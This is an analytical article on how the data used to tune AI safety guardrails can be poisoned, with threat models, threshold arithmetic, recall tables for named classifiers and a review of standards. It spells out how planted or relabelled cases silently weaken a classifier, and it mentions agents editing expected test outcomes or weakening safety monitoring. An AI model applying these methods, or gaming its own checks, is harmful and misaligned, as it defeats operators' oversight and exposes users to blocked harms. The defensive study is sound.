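# Can the test suites used to tune safety policies be attacked to weaken those policies?

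## How a safety policy is tuned on test data

A safety policy is the set of rules, written or learned, that decides which requests or outputs an AI system blocks. Operators tune it on labelled test cases, which they use to set the blocking threshold, choose between versions and decide whether to release it. An attacker who can add, remove or relabel those cases can therefore weaken the policy without editing it themselves. The damage depends on which cases the attacker can reach and on whether the operator also checks the policy against cases the attacker cannot reach.

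A guardrail is the component that applies a policy to live traffic. It checks what the user typed, what the main model is writing, or both, and steps in when something breaks the rules. It can do this without refusing outright. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, came with a biology guardrail that hands blocked requests to a less capable model.

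### Two forms of policy

The older way to implement a safety policy is to train a classifier that scores how likely each input or output is to break the policy. The guardrail blocks whatever scores above a set number, called the blocking threshold. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers of such classifiers collect thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content, label them using a written policy and train the classifier on them. Training doesn't include the policy text, so the classifier learns whatever pattern separates the safe examples from the unsafe ones, and developers must retrain it when the rules change.

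In the newer form, the policy is a written document, and its writers change it by editing the text. A reasoning model, which is a language model that works through a problem in text before answering, takes in the policy along with the content to judge and returns a verdict with its reasoning. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, works this way.

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes how test cases are used to edit a policy. Policy experts write a guideline, then pick and label a small number of examples to create a "golden set". The model labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask the model for its reasons, look for the ambiguity in the policy and rewrite the passage. They repeat this until they are satisfied. The process is vulnerable because the experts treat a disagreement as a sign of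 unclear wording. If a label in the golden set is wrong and nobody suspects it, they will try to clarify a passage that was already correct.

These systems are scored against the same labels. For its *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI gave the model several policies at once and counted a case as correct only if the answer matched the golden set on every policy. The larger version scored 46.3%, and OpenAI's internal tool, Safety Reasoner, scored 52.2%. All-or-nothing scoring lowers these figures. Wrong labels would lower them too, because a model that judged the case correctly would be marked wrong.

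In March 2026 OpenAI published ready-made written policies for developers whose products teenagers use. They cover six areas, including graphic violence, dangerous challenges and age-restricted goods. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) warns that even experienced teams struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, which can lead to gaps in protection or filtering that is far too broad. OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack* therefore pairs each policy with a validation file, a table of test cases for that policy alone. Its instructions tell developers to adapt the wording to their own product and to run the matching file before they ship a change. For a small developer, that file may well be the only measure of whether an edit helped.

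The two forms are often combined. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform a model reasoning from the policy, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. In biology, it uses small, fast classifiers to find relevant content, which Safety Reasoner then reviews. Anthropic instead writes a document of rules, which it calls a constitution, produces training examples from it and trains a classifier on those examples.

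### One policy from first cases to release

Suppose a company runs a general chatbot and wants a policy against biological misuse. The policy has to block help with weapons without blocking nurses, students and vaccine researchers. The company has trained a classifier and now has to tune it.

Tuning a safety policy begins with collecting two sets of requests. The benign set contains harmless requests and is used to measure how often the guardrail blocks by mistake. The harmful set contains requests that the guardrail should block and is used to measure how many it catches. Harmless requests are easy to find. For example, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, drew about 5,000 biology questions from chat logs, medical question sets and similar sources, and set their threshold so that the classifier flagged 1% of them.

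Harmful cases take more work to collect. Companies get them from past traffic, from red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) and from language models. The pipeline that produced training data for Bowers and colleagues could also produce test cases. A language model extracts each rule from a document describing prohibited content, then writes both dangerous and harmless questions for that rule, varying the speaker's expertise, the tone and the type of information. Some of the harmless questions contain many pathogen names, so that technical vocabulary alone is not mistaken for bad intent.

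The next step is labelling, which is hard in biology because beneficial work can resemble harmful work. To produce a live vaccine, for example, scientists must grow the pathogen that the vaccine is meant to stop. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports biology results in three groups: severe, dual-use (work that could serve either a cure or a weapon) and benign. A company with only two labels must choose one of them for dual-use cases, so whoever writes that part of the labelling instructions decides many labels at once.

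Now the company runs the classifier over both sets and picks the blocking threshold. A common method starts from the number of mistakes on harmless requests that the company can live with, say 1%. With 10,000 benign cases, it sorts them by score and puts the threshold between the 100th and the 101st from the top. The counts might then look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
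|---|---|---|---|
| Benign set | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Harmful set | 450 | 50 | 500 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the guardrail blocks, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it blocks, here 450 out of 500, or 90%. The other 50 harmful cases got through, so the false negative rate, which is always one minus recall, is 10%. As the threshold rises, the false positive rate and recall either fall or stay the same. The threshold was chosen using only the benign set, and that choice determined the recall on the harmful set.

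Real systems follow the same pattern with stricter numbers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic guardrails whose thresholds they set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In one of their designs, a classifier that uses little compute screens conversations for a second one that uses more. A flag from the first classifier only sends the conversation to the second, so they set the first threshold using red-team cases instead. They chose it to catch the vast majority of those cases, and let about a tenth of all traffic go on to the second classifier.

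A classifier's false positive rate depends on the prompts used to measure it. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's earlier work on the method, wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one exam benchmark and 26% of those in a harder one. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors for jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a system's safeguards), reports a similar problem with a threshold chosen using 200 curated harmless prompts. The false positive rate stayed close to its 5% target on new prompts from the same source but missed the target on prompts from real users. The kind of prompts used to choose the threshold, rather than their number, explained the gap.

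Our company probably has several candidate classifiers, and it compares them on a validation set, the cases it keeps for choosing between versions. A fair comparison holds the false positive rate equal, since otherwise a candidate can win on recall by blocking more. Even then, a version can do better on one set of cases and worse on another. OpenAI, for example, tested how its GPT-5.6 Sol model responds to biology requests without any guardrail around it. On severe cases, the model avoided unsafe answers 94.3% of the time, slightly worse than its predecessor GPT-5.5 at 95.8%. On benign cases, it avoided needless refusals 98.9% of the time, up from 91.7%. Whether the new model is an improvement depends on how much weight the operator gives each set.

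Many such figures depend on a grader, the person or model that decides whether the policy handled a test case correctly. Cunningham and colleagues had language models use a checklist for each question to grade the answers that red-teamers extracted. By that measure, two of their designs each had just under 0.009 serious bypasses per thousand attempts, and the later one needed less than a fifth of the computing power. Those rates are rough because they are based on two bypasses in one design and five in the other.

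The company then tests the winning candidate on the regression suite, a fixed list of cases with expected outcomes that it reruns after every change. The suite is needed because average performance can improve even when an old protection is lost. A new classifier might catch 460 harmful cases where the old one caught 450, but miss a bypass that the company had already fixed. The company uses the suite's results in its release gate, the rule that a new version ships only if its results meet set conditions, such as recall of at least 90% and no failure on any past bypass.

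Some operators add a trial on live traffic before the new version takes over. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system in shadow, where it scored real conversations but its verdicts had no effect on users. It flagged 0.05% of them, while the earlier system had a refusal rate of 0.38%. The trial also matters for security because the people who maintain the test files do not choose the traffic.

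After release, the company adds cases based on reported incidents to the data it will use in the next round of tuning. If someone reports a bypass, it adds similar cases to the harmful set and the regression suite; if nurses complain that the chatbot blocks questions about lab results, it adds those questions to the benign set. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic dealt with a bypass of its cybersecurity guardrail that researchers at Amazon had found. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but the change also caused more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges.

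### Training and tuning

Training data set the classifier's internal numbers, which turn a request into a score. Tuning data don't change the scores. Developers use them to calibrate the policy by setting its threshold, to choose between finished candidates, and to approve a version for release. The distinction matters because most experiments on data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of data so that a system behaves as an attacker wants, target training data. Bowers and colleagues, for example, hid a backdoor in a classifier by adding mislabelled training examples. Someone who corrupts tuning data can instead cause developers to set a bad threshold for a sound classifier or approve a bad classifier.

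When developers revise a written policy prompt until its results agree with a golden set, the golden set shapes the policy much as training data shape a classifier, although no model is trained. The instructions for OpenAI's teen safety pack recommend using each of its files both to improve a prompt and for regression testing, so the cases that guide an edit are also used to test it. A holdout, a set of cases kept out of tuning and used only as an independent check, would separate the two uses, but developers have to build it themselves.

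### What counts as a weakened policy

The simplest kind of weakening is lower recall everywhere. With the counts in the table, if the threshold drifts upwards until the guardrail blocks only 20 benign cases and 350 harmful ones, recall drops from 90% to 70% and the false positive rate drops from 1% to 0.2%. A manager who watches only complaints will therefore think the policy got better. A harmful set that hasn't been tampered with reveals the loss immediately, so an attacker has a reason to tamper with that set too.

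A policy can also start failing on one kind of input while its average score barely changes. If 10 of the 500 harmful cases are in a particular language and the guardrail starts to miss all of them, recall falls by at most two percentage points. If the set has no cases in that language, recall does not change. Such gaps can occur without an attacker. Cunningham and colleagues found that Anthropic's earlier classifiers, which judged a model's answer without the question that prompted it, missed harmful answers written in coded language. A backdoor is a gap that an attacker creates deliberately. It appears only when an input contains a feature the attacker chose, and nobody else has reason to test for that feature.

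The remaining kind of attack works through the operator. A guardrail that raises too many false alarms annoys customers, and eventually the operator loosens it. Anthropic came under strong pressure of this sort with Fable 5, although no attacker was involved and it had expected the problem. It launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged the model could give real help to someone building a weapon. Users reported sessions that stopped mid-task, and the over-blocking became a running joke, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the constitution with advice from experts, retrained the classifier and cut the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model by about 85%. It also checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests,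 but did not give a recall figure in the announcement.

A classifier that better separates harmful from harmless requests can block fewer harmless ones at the same recall, so fewer false alarms need not mean less protection. Raising the threshold on the old classifier also reduces false alarms, but it lets more harmful requests through. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the successor released in September, reports fewer false positives from the cybersecurity guardrail than Fable 5 had at launch, even though the company had widened its safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. An operator in a hurry may raise the threshold instead of improving the classifier. An attacker can encourage this by filling the benign set with requests that are less innocent than their labels, which makes the guardrail look overzealous.

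## Which files and people can change the outcome

A threat model is a written account of what an attacker might want from a system, which parts they could reach and what they could do with them. For tuning data, the easiest way to build one is to start with the decisions made using the data and work backwards through the chain of files, scripts and people behind each one. In the biology example, the company has to set a blocking threshold, choose between candidate classifiers and approve a release.

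The threshold that decides what the guardrail blocks is a number in a settings file, but it depends on the benign set, which a script drew from chat logs containing whatever users typed. A stranger with a free account could therefore influence the threshold without permission to open the settings file. An ordinary permissions list doesn't show this route because it records who can edit a file but not where the contents come from. For tuning data, the useful part of an asset inventory is the record of how assets depend on one another, which ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers to include.

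The table applies this to eleven artifacts that a company like ours would have. "Ordinary review" means that a colleague reads a change before it takes effect. Permissions differ between companies, so the last two columns describe a common arrangement that each operator should check against its own.

| Artifact | Decision it moves | Who can usually write to it | Would ordinary review notice a change? |
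|---|---|---|---|
| Benign set | Where the threshold goes | Data team, suppliers, users whose chats the company samples | Rarely; a few odd rows in 10,000 look like noise |
| Harmful set | Whether recall looks high enough | Safety team, red-teamers, contractors | Additions perhaps, deletions seldom |
| Validation split (which cases go into the validation set) | Which candidate wins | Machine-learning engineers, pipeline software | Seldom; the change is a list of case numbers |
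| Labels and labelling guide | Every figure computed from the labels | Labelling contractors, policy staff | The guide yes, a single label no |
| Grader prompts | Whether an answer passes or fails | Evaluation engineers | The wording yes, its effect on scores no |
| Expected outcomes | Whether the regression suite passes | Any engineer who maintains tests | It looks like routine upkeep |
| Threshold setting | What the guardrail blocks from now on | Operations staff, build accounts | Yes in a versioned file, no on a dashboard |
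| Filtering and sampling scripts | Which cases enter the sets at all | Data engineers, AI coding agents | The code yes, the cases it drops no |
| User reports | Which failures the company hears about | Anyone with an account | No; strangers are supposed to write them |
| Incident queue | Which reports become test cases | Support staff, sorting software | Rarely; closing a ticket is normal work |
| Synthetic-data generator | The mix and wording of cases in both sets | Machine-learning engineers, model supplier | Its instructions yes, most of its output no |

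Expected outcomes are probably the easiest thing to change openly without raising suspicion. Engineers edit them often, because some old cases need new outcomes when a company revises its policy. A change from "block" to "allow" with the comment "updated for the new policy" looks the same whether or not the person who made it is honest.

A reviewer can understand every line of a filtering script and still not know which cases it removes. For example, a rule that drops very long prompts removes much of the harmful set if most of the company's known jailbreaks are long, even though it looks like routine cleanup. Someone has to compare the sets before and after the change to notice this, and code review doesn't normally involve looking at data.

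An operator can use the table to decide what to secure first. The riskiest items are those where many people can make changes, reviewers see little of those changes, and the decision affected is important. For our company, these are the benign set, the expected outcomes and the scripts. The threshold setting matters just as much but is easier to guard, because it is one number and a second person can approve each change.

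### Who can reach them

Outside users can only add material, such as chats, complaints and bug reports, and the company decides what to keep, so one account has little influence. But an attacker can easily create many accounts. *Development-time threats*, part of a guide from the security nonprofit OWASP, gives the example of fake accounts that post positive reviews until a recommendation system promotes the product. Fake accounts could likewise complain that a guardrail blocks some supposedly harmless kind of question, or submit jailbreaks chosen to skew the next round of tuning.

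A dataset contributor or supplier can also alter and delete examples, though only in the part they deliver. The company often has no earlier copy to compare that part with. OWASP warns that some datasets are lists of links, and that the content behind a link can change after collection. If a benign set consisted of links to public posts, the people who wrote them could edit the posts after the company had approved the set.

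A trusted contributor can hide an attack in test files, as happened in 2024 with xz Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to the project for more than two years and became a maintainer. In early 2024 that account added two files to the project's test folder. They looked like samples for checking how the program handles good and damaged input, but they contained malicious code. A modified build script, included in the release packages but not in the public source repository, extracted the code and built it into the xz library. The code gave the holder of a secret key a way into some servers through their remote login service. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor in March 2024 while investigating why logins took about half a second longer than they should.

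The test files raised no suspicion because a compression project needs damaged samples and people can't read compressed data. Strange content in a harmful set would be similarly easy to explain, since some jailbreaks look like gibberish. However, the xz attack only used the files as a hiding place and didn't need any test to give a wrong answer. A smaller episode from the same campaign is closer to our subject because it involved a change to the testing itself. OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that tests open-source programs by feeding them random input. In 2023, Jia Tan asked its maintainers to build xz without a feature that the backdoor later relied on, and they accepted the change, which looked like a fix for a technical problem.

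An insider, meaning an employee or contractor with legitimate access, may be able to read, add to, alter and delete much of what the table lists. On 14 May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone, whom it didn't name, had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. It then published the system prompts and promised extra checks to stop employees from changing them without review.

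A system prompt, like a grader prompt or a labelling guide, is a short text that steers a whole system, though it isn't tuning data. A company may guard any of these texts less carefully than its code. The public saw Grok's answers, so the problem came out quickly, but nobody outside a company sees what its grader writes. If someone told the grader to be lenient about one topic, the only sign might be slightly better test results.

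A build account is a software account that runs the pipeline that fetches data, calculates scores and deploys the result. It can often write to nearly everything in the table, and so can an attacker who steals its key. OWASP suggests monitoring for suspicious changes to data, such as changes outside office hours, but a build account also makes legitimate changes at night. The attacker may not need to steal the key. OWASP points out that software from outside suppliers often runs inside the development environment, where a malicious component could reach the data directly.

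AI agents now also do some of this work. An agent that fixes failing tests needs permission to edit them, and the quickest way to make a regression suite pass may be to change the expected outcome. An agent can do this without any attacker prompting it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

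An outsider can also exploit an agent's permissions. If the same agent reads user reports and edits test files, instructions planted in a report might lead it to make a change that the report's writer had no permission to make. The threat model should then assume that the outside user can do anything the agent can, unless the system separates reading reports from editing tests.

### Reading, adding, altering and deleting

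The number of test cases an attacker must change depends heavily on whether they can delete cases or only add them. Suppose the release gate requires 90% recall on 500 harmful cases, and a weak new version catches only 425, or 85%, so it should fail. An attacker who can only add cases needs 250 more harmful ones that the new version catches easily, for a total of 675 out of 750. With the power to delete, the attacker needs to remove only 28 of the 75 missed cases, because 425 out of 472 is just over 90%.

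Altering cases is more discreet than deleting them because the set stays the same size. If the attacker rewrites 25 of the missed cases so that the classifier catches them, it catches 450 out of 500. The attacker can also relabel missed cases as benign. Relabelling 28 of them raises recall exactly as much as deleting them would. It also slightly lowers the measured false positive rate, because the classifier already lets those requests through and they now count as correct. In all these examples, the weak version of the classifier ships unchanged.

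Deleting or altering cases works this well only if the attacker knows which ones the new version misses. Deleting 28 cases at random would leave recall at about 85% on average. Adding cases requires less knowledge, because it isn't hard to guess what any reasonable classifier would catch.

The power to read therefore strengthens the other powers, and it is useful on its own because an attacker can see what the company doesn't test. If the regression suite holds 300 past bypasses in English and none in Swahili, the attacker knows to start with Swahili. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning that access to data, code or model parameters may be crucial for mounting stronger attacks, even when attackers cannot modify them.

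Reading the test files doesn't weaken the policy, and the attacker still has to find a prompt that works. Anyone can already read the validation files that OpenAI published with its teen safety policies, so a developer who tests only with those files can't hide what the tests cover. Small developers who would otherwise have no test cases are probably still better off using them.

### What laws, standards and threat catalogues name

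Most published threat models define data poisoning as an attack on training data, but some of them also list test data among the assets to protect. An operator who works from the attack descriptions may therefore miss the regression suite, and is more likely to consider it when working from the asset lists.

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, on the cybersecurity of high-risk systems, lists manipulation of the training data set and of pre-trained components used in training, inputs designed to fool the model, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. It does not list manipulation of validation or testing data. Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, but has no provision aimed at someone who corrupts the data on purpose.

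It is odd that Article 15(5) omits validation data when it covers attacks, because the Act's definition of validation data includes data used for tuning a system's "non-learnable parameters". A blocking threshold is such a parameter, so a benign set used to choose it arguably counts as validation data.

Article 15(5) opens with a broader duty for high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Tampering with a release suite to get a weak guardrail approved would fit that description if an outsider did it, but might not if an employee did, since an employee is hardly a third party. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read Article 15 as treating deliberate interference as a cybersecurity problem and accidents as a robustness problem.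 They point out that this conflicts with the EU's Cybersecurity Act, which covers both. The distinction is especially hard to apply to tuning data, because an operator who finds 28 wrong labels usually can't tell whether someone planted them.

There are good grounds for reading the Act's cybersecurity duty broadly. Recital 76 introduces training data and trained models with "such as", so they are examples rather than a complete list. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), written when the Act was still a proposal, explains that the requirement applies to the whole AI system and that providers should assess risks in light of the system's design. If a provider's release decision depends on a test suite, that assessment should include the suite. But, as Nolte and colleagues note, Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, and the guardrail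 on a general chatbot will often fall outside it.

The draft European standard prEN 18282, CEN/CLC/JTC 21's *Artificial intelligence*, is meant to support Article 15(5) with detailed requirements. It went out for comment in May 2026, and the German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), was open for comment until 15 July, so the wording may still change. The draft's scope repeats the Act's list of attacks. Its definition of data poisoning covers data used to train the model and data that the system consults while running. The definition does not include validation and testing data, which the draft defines separately in wording copied from the Act.

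The draft counts tampering with model parameters as model poisoning, and a note in CEN/CLC/JTC 21's list of terms allows "parameters" to include configuration settings. Editing the blocking threshold directly could therefore count as model poisoning, but corrupting the benign cases that produce the same threshold fits neither definition well. The draft also has a binding annex of AI-specific assets, so a provider may have to protect its test data under the annex even though the definitions leave that data out.

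MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, doesn't quite cover this attack either. Its *Poison Training Data* entry covers changes to the data or labels in datasets that a model uses, but the harm it describes is a vulnerability in models trained on those datasets. The *Erode Dataset Integrity* entry could apply to any dataset. However, it describes an attacker who wants to make the data less useful, reduce trust in them and waste people's time on corrections, whereas someone who tampers with a release suite wants people to keep trusting it.

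In its catalogue, NIST uses "testing data control" to mean changing the inputs that a model receives after deployment, not controlling a test suite. NIST also describes integrity attacks, which make a system misperform in the way the attacker wants, as happening either in training or at deployment, but tuning happens between those two stages.

In the 2025 edition of OWASP's list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* limited data poisoning to pre-training, fine-tuning and embedding data (embeddings are the numerical form of text that search systems use). The current edition, released in August (OWASP, 2026), covers poisoning anywhere a system ingests, transforms, retrieves or reuses data, according to a summary by Respan (2026), a company that sells AI testing tools. Turning user reports into test cases is surely reuse, although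 Respan's example stages don't include evaluation.

The new ranking gives a quarter of its weight to recorded incidents and the rest to a community vote. Respan puts the number of classified incidents at 6,639. The ranking method probably undercounts attacks on tuning data, because a successful attack looks like a good test result, so nobody reports it.

The longer OWASP guide, the source of the fake-review example, is the clearest exception to the complaint. OWASP lists training, test and validation data among the assets whose integrity developers should check, and tells companies to add all three to their existing list of development assets. It nearly covers grader prompts too, since it calls for protecting reward functions, which score a model's answers during training. But its entry on data poisoning is about data that the model learns from, and treats the test set as a defence. In an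 example about a missile that attackers have taught to mistake houses for fighter planes, OWASP says a good test set may detect the problem, which is true only if the attackers couldn't change the test set too.

ETSI also defines data poisoning as an attack on training data, but several of its requirements cover more than that. Developers and operators must protect "training or test data" against unauthorised access. They must repeat their checks on data when they revise a model in response to user feedback, which is relevant to the user reports and incident queue in the table. They must also address the security risks of any new or updated setting, including a blocking threshold. ETSI recommends, but does not require, an audit log of changes to system prompts and other configuration. Such a log would help with insiders and AI agents, who pass access checks because their access is usually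 authorised.

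## Setting the blocking threshold on benign examples

The usual rule for setting a blocking threshold depends on α, the share of harmless requests the operator is willing to block by mistake, and n, the number of cases in the benign set. A script sorts the cases from highest to lowest score, counts down αn places (rounding down) and puts the threshold just above the next score.

Bowers and colleagues used roughly n = 5,000 and α = 1%, which gives an allowance of 50 cases. The rule uses only the scores of these cases, not their text, and the threshold depends on the scores around 50th place. Lowering the scores of the thousands of cases further down would not move the threshold, so an attacker only has to change the top of the list.

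### How planted cases use up the allowance

Suppose an attacker gets m extra cases into the benign set, all labelled harmless and all scoring higher than any genuine case. They could be harmful requests with the wrong label, or harmless requests written to look dangerous. The set now has n + m cases, so the allowance grows slightly, to α(n + m). But the planted cases are at the top of the list and use up m places. The number of genuine benign cases that the guardrail can still block is therefore

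α(n + m) − m.

Each planted case adds α to the allowance but uses up one whole place in it, so the allowance left for genuine cases reaches zero when m = αn/(1 − α). Beyond that point, the planted cases outnumber the places, so the script stops counting partway through them and sets the threshold next to one of their scores. The attacker then controls the threshold by choosing how high the planted cases score.

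For 5,000 genuine cases and a 1% target, the breaking point is 50.5 planted cases. With 25 planted cases, the guardrail blocks only 25 genuine ones, so the real false positive rate is 0.5%. With 50, the guardrail blocks no genuine cases. With 51, the attacker sets the threshold, yet the script still reports a rate within the target because the guardrail blocks 50 of 5,051 "benign" cases, or 0.99%.

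The attacker controls the threshold once planted cases make up more than a share α of the whole set, where α is the target false-positive rate. If the operator collects more benign cases, the attacker needs to plant more, but the required share stays the same. A stricter target lowers that share. At the 0.1% target that Cunningham and colleagues used, 11 planted cases would be enough in a benign set of 10,000. Operators who tolerate the fewest false positives are therefore the easiest to attack this way.

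An attacker who can edit cases but not add them needs about the same number. Rewriting 51 of the 5,000 cases to score very high also fills the 50 places and leaves one extra case.

### The effect on recall

How much this weakens protection depends on where harmful requests score. Suppose the scores of benign requests follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of harmful requests follow the same curve centred on 3. The threshold that blocks 1% of benign requests is then 2.33, and 75% of harmful requests score above it.

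| Planted cases | Threshold | Real false positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 1% | 75% |
| 25 | 2.58 | 0.5% | 66% |
| 50 | about 3.5 | almost zero | about 30% |
| 51, all scoring about 5 | 5 | almost zero | 2% |

The first 25 planted cases reduce recall by nine percentage points, and the next 25 reduce it by about 36. High scores are rare among benign cases, so each planted case that displaces a genuine one raises the threshold by more than the last. With 50 planted cases, the threshold is set by the highest-scoring genuine case of the 5,000, so the exact recall depends on that one score, which varies by chance.

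An attacker can lower recall without using extreme scores. If someone mislabels 51 ordinary harmful requests as benign, which a careless labelling contractor could do by accident, and their scores are spread around 3 like those of other harmful requests, the threshold in this model rises to about 2.7 and recall falls to about 63%.

The model is only an illustration, because real scores don't follow neat bell curves. Harmful requests of one kind often score close together, so a small change in the threshold can sharply reduce recall on that kind. *Beyond AUROC* gives an example from MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's internal representation in the model with stored examples. On Llama 2, MTK caught all of one family of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 7.6%, but only 11% of them at 5.4%. An attacker who moved the threshold from the first setting to the second could get most of that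 family past the detector.

Results from widely used safety classifiers suggest how planted cases would affect them. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) wrote each of 647 harmful requests in three versions that had the same aim but stated it more or less openly. Google's Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused 344 requests when asked bluntly but answered them in a softer version. These requests most need a guardrail, because the model won't refuse the softer wording itself.

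Karne set each classifier's threshold on 10,000 benign WildChat prompts, first at a 1% false positive rate and then at other rates. None of the prompts were planted, but by the arithmetic above, 50 planted prompts with top scores would turn a 1% target into a real rate of 0.5%, and 90 would turn it into 0.1%. Karne's results at those stricter rates therefore show roughly what such an attack would achieve.

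| Classifier | Missed at 1% | Missed at 0.5% (as if 50 planted) | Missed at 0.1% (as if 90 planted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 162 of 344 | 238 | 323 |
| WildGuard | 177 | 221 | 298 |
| Qwen3Guard | 245 | 302 | 344 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 321 | 330 | 338 |

With 90 planted prompts, under 1% of the set, Qwen3Guard would miss all of these requests. Llama Guard 3 already catches few of them, so planted prompts can't weaken it much further. The row for gpt-oss-safeguard is the least precise, because its scores cluster so close to the maximum that numerical noise decides some verdicts.

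These are hard cases, and a company's own harmful set may contain easier ones. At the 1% threshold, Qwen3Guard flagged 99% of the blunt versions but only 40% of the indirect ones. A company with a harmful set of blunt requests might therefore miss much of the damage, even if nobody had tampered with the set.

### Thresholds set on harmful cases

Operators can instead choose the threshold that catches a given share of the harmful set, as Cunningham and colleagues did for their first classifier. Suppose our company wants to catch 95% of 1,000 harmful cases. The script sorts the cases by score and sets the threshold just above the 50th lowest, so the guardrail misses those 50.

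An attacker who can delete cases removes those 50, which are the hardest to catch. That leaves 950 cases, and the 5% allowance lets the guardrail miss another 47. It now misses 97 of the original 1,000, so its true recall is about 90%. An attacker who can only add cases gets the same result by adding 1,000 that any classifier would catch. This doubles the allowance to 100 misses, all of which are among the original cases.

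Either way, the script still reports 95%. In the bell-curve model, the false positive rate falls from about 9% to about 4%, which looks like an improvement.

A threshold set on harmful cases is harder for an attacker to raise than one set on benign cases. To bring true recall down to 80%, the attacker would have to delete the 158 hardest cases or add 3,000 easy ones. Each easy harmful case adds only one twentieth of an allowed miss, whereas each planted benign case uses up a whole allowed false alarm. Low-scoring cases added to the harmful set each use up a whole allowed miss and lower the threshold, so submitted jailbreaks can cause false alarms.

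When the harmful set is small, each case in it has far more influence on the threshold. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studied guardrails that check the actions of AI agents and proved that a threshold set on harmful cases can guarantee a limit on misses, provided the harmful cases used for tuning resemble the ones that arrive later. Ray then tested the method on 23 models acting as judges, using 35 harmful instructions and 97 harmless ones. With a 5% limit, the method made every judge block everything. With a 10% limit, Gemma 2 9B missed 1% of harmful instructions and blocked 78% of harmless ones.

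The small sample explains much of this. Ray used half the cases to set each threshold, and only 17 or 18 of those were harmful. A 5% guarantee of this kind needs at least 19 harmful cases, however good the judge is. At 10%, the method allows no misses among so few cases, so the lowest-scoring harmful case alone sets the threshold. Anyone who could change that case could therefore change the policy.

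### An older version of the attack

Security researchers described the poisoning of benign data long before chatbots needed safeguards. *Polygraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2005) presented a system that automatically wrote signatures for worms, programs that spread between computers by themselves. A signature is a pattern of bytes that a network filter looks for. These worms changed most of their content with every infection, so the system looked for the few pieces that had to stay the same for the attack to work.

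Some of those pieces also occur in ordinary traffic. Polygraph therefore compared its candidate signatures with an "innocuous pool" of harmless traffic, to avoid using any that would raise too many false alarms. Newsome and colleagues saw that a worm's author could exploit this by working out which signature Polygraph would produce, creating harmless traffic that matches it, and getting that traffic into the pool before releasing the worm. The correct signature then appears to cause too many false alarms, and the system may reject it.

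The planted traffic was harmless, so checking its labels would not have found an error. An attacker could do the same to a guardrail. If our company writes a new rule to catch a known bypass, planted harmless chats that match the rule can make its false positive rate look too high for us to deploy it.

Newsome and colleagues proposed two defences but didn't test them. One is to use a pool of traffic that is perhaps a month old, so that the attacker has to plant traffic and then wait before releasing the worm. If the worm relies on a known flaw, the wait gives people time to fix it. This probably helps a guardrail less, because planted chats will eventually reach the benign set, and in the meantime nobody is necessarily fixing the weakness that the attacker wants to use. Old traffic also lacks topics that users have only recently started asking about.

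The other defence is to run many monitors in different places, each with a pool collected locally, since poisoning all the pools is much harder than poisoning one. A company could also set thresholds on separate benign sets from different sources and investigate if the thresholds differ widely. This only works if the sources are separate, because an attacker who can poison one source of chat logs can affect every set drawn from it.

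### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use labelled cases to turn a model's scores into decisions with a guaranteed error rate. The labelled cases are called the calibration set, and for a blocking threshold they are simply the benign set. The method gives each new request the number

p = (1 + the number of benign cases that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

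and blocks the request if p is at most α. With 5,000 cases and a 1% target, this is one case stricter than the ordinary rule. In return there is a theorem, which holds for any classifier and any pattern of scores, that the chance of blocking a harmless request is at most α. The condition is that the benign set and new harmless requests are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source and only chance decided which ones ended up in the set.

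Planted cases break that condition, but high-scoring ones do not violate the theorem's guarantee that the false positive rate is at most α, because they push the rate below α. The theorem does not limit how many harmful requests get through.

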